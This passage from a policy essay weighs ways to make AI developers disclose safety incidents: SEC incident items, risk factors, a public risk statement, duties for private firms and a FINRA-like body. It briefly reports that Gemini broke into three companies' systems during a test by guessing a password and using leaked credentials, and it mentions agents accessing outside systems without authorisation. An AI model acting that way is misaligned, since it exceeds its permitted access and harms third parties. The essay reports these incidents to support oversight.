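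Guidance would be the quickest part because it explains existing duties and does not need the full rulemaking process. The history of cybersecurity disclosure suggests that guidance alone would not be enough. SEC staff published guidance on cyber risks in 2011, and the Commission issued its own in 2018, but Form 8-K had no dedicated cybersecurity item until the 2023 rule.

The incident item would do more to speed up disclosure. An investor in Anthropic could learn of a serious breach by an agent within days instead of waiting for the 10-K. The item could also cover a company's model attacking someone else's systems, which Item 1.05 does not. Because an 8-K is public, it would also help outsiders.

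Its weakness is the materiality test. Anthropic could have decided that the gap in its weapons filters was immaterial, since it lost no customers and apparently nobody was hurt. The SEC could avoid this by listing events that always require a report, as it already does for a change of auditor. An agent's unauthorised access to an outside system could be one of them. It is harder to say whether an agency whose job is to protect investors should require reports that investors don't need, and a company that disliked the rule would probably ask a court to decide.

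A standing 10-K section would suit subjects that change slowly, such as how a company tests its models and who can stop a launch. Readers could compare the answers of Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic each year. But the companies would still describe risk without common measures, and without required figures, the section could soon go largely unread.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has complained that companies' risk factors are too long. Since 2020, a company with more than 15 pages of them has had to add a summary of up to two pages. Anthropic's section is 93 pages long. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers have little reason to cut a warning, because each one may help the company if the risk comes true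 and investors sue.

Atkins's complaint is a good argument against asking for more warnings, but a weaker one against Strauss and O'Reilly's incident item, which would have companies report facts. Four sentences on what an agent did, when, to whom and how the company found out would be more useful than another page on what agents might do. If the SEC shortened the risk factors and added the incident item, investors could learn more from a shorter filing.

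### A separate statement for the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks even good investor disclosure leaves out too many people. He writes that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophic risk, job losses and rogue agents, but only as possible costs to the company. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else.

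Chakravorti bases the idea on a register of AI harms he assembled with the charity Oxfam. It has 103 entries so far, ranks risks by severity, and records who was harmed and whether remedies exist. The examples he says are missing from the prospectus include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text.

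None of these harms came from Claude, and the Dutch algorithm is older than Anthropic, so the company could say little about them beyond agreeing that they were bad. A statement would be more useful if it had to cover harms linked to the developer's products, its contractors and its customers' use of its models. Otherwise, each developer could publish the same general essay about AI and society.

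His suggestion on human oversight is more specific. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. In the new statement, a company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. For example, if one official in a benefits office must approve 400 of a model's decisions in an eight-hour day, the official has 72 seconds for each. An applicant who loses a payment by mistake would learn more from that figure than from an assurance that a human reviews every case. The office would have to supply the figure, since the developer may not know it.

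The statement could build on a duty Anthropic already has. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report at least every two years on how it has served that purpose and those people. But the company has to give this report only to its shareholders, and Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures on the subject describe effort more than results.

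The Risk Report is a better starting point in some respects. It appears more often, anyone can read it, and it already assesses harm to outsiders. But it covers only catastrophic risks, so it would leave out a model that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people. Anthropic could add a short section on such harms without writing a third long document. Other developers would need a legal requirement to report them, since most have no comparable report to extend.

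Chakravorti also argues that many costs to outsiders eventually reach shareholders. For example, if customers get their productivity gains by skimping on checks, the gains may shrink once they pay for proper checks. Strauss and O'Reilly agree with him on this, but disagree about harms that the company will never have to pay for, or will pay for too late to affect today's share price. On those harms, the evidence from the materiality test favours Chakravorti.

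### Listed companies that say less, and private ones that need not say anything

SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has been a listed company since June 2026. According to KSAT, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its registration statement, though a page count does not show which company was more honest. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so its investors have to divide their attention between faults in Grok and problems in its other large businesses, such as a failed launch.

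The materiality test makes this worse. Suppose a model's failure costs its developer $400 million. That is 2 percent of the value of a separate company worth $20 billion, but only 0.04 percent of the value of a parent worth $1 trillion. After a merger, the owner would probably no longer have to disclose the same failure. SpaceX must report material changes to its risk factors in its 10-Qs, but "material" is judged for SpaceX as a whole.

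Google's experience is further evidence that a stock market listing does not guarantee prompt disclosure. Its Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, guessing a password in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the others. Google disclosed this on 18 September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Its parent, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004, and its quarterly report covering May was due by 10 August. The incident was presumably too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

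OpenAI does not have to file any of these reports yet, and it does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic was in the same position until this autumn. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors, more than the $81 billion in its public offering. Those investors could ask for information privately, but the public had no such right, however large the company became.

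The shareholder threshold that Congress introduced in 1964 does not close this gap, because a company can raise enormous sums from a few funds and stay below it. Since 2012 the threshold has generally been 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors, and employees who received shares as pay do not count. Strauss and O'Reilly's fourth part, wider duties for large private companies, is therefore essential to their plan. Without that part, a developer could avoid the new incident item by delaying its public offering.

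A developer's size is a better test than its number of shareholders for deciding whether it must report on safety. Hospitals and government agencies face the same danger from a private developer's agents as from a listed one's. SB 53 uses thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it already applies to both private and listed developers.

### A body like FINRA

Some 2026 proposals would send reports to a new organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can punish them.

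FINRA's reporting rules address several problems that have come up in AI. A broker must report certain events, such as a finding that it broke securities law, within 30 days of when it knew "or should have known" about them, so it cannot delay the deadline just by failing to look. Brokers must also send FINRA quarterly statistics on written customer complaints, which give the regulator a regular count as well as individual cases. The public can look up a broker's disciplinary record in a free online database.

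An AI version could cover OpenAI and Anthropic equally, because membership would depend on developing frontier models, not on selling shares. It could hire specialists to read the confidential internal-use summaries that California's emergency office may never analyse. If the states agreed, developers might send it one report instead of separate ones to several states. It could publish a short version of each incident report once disclosure was safe.

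The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the idea. Whatever one's view of regulation, choosing who receives the reports raises a separate problem. The US has thousands of brokers but only a handful of frontier developers, so three or four companies could provide most of the new body's money and expertise. They might influence which incidents count, and their staff could learn about competitors' weaknesses from the reports. A small developer would have good reason to hesitate before sending the body a frank account of a failure.

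Keeping company representatives away from individual reports would reduce the second risk. Reducing the first would require independent directors and a government agency that could overrule the body's definitions, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules. Developers and investors would still need the SEC's forms, because model safety specialists have little reason to ask whether $5 billion of computing power was a good purchase.
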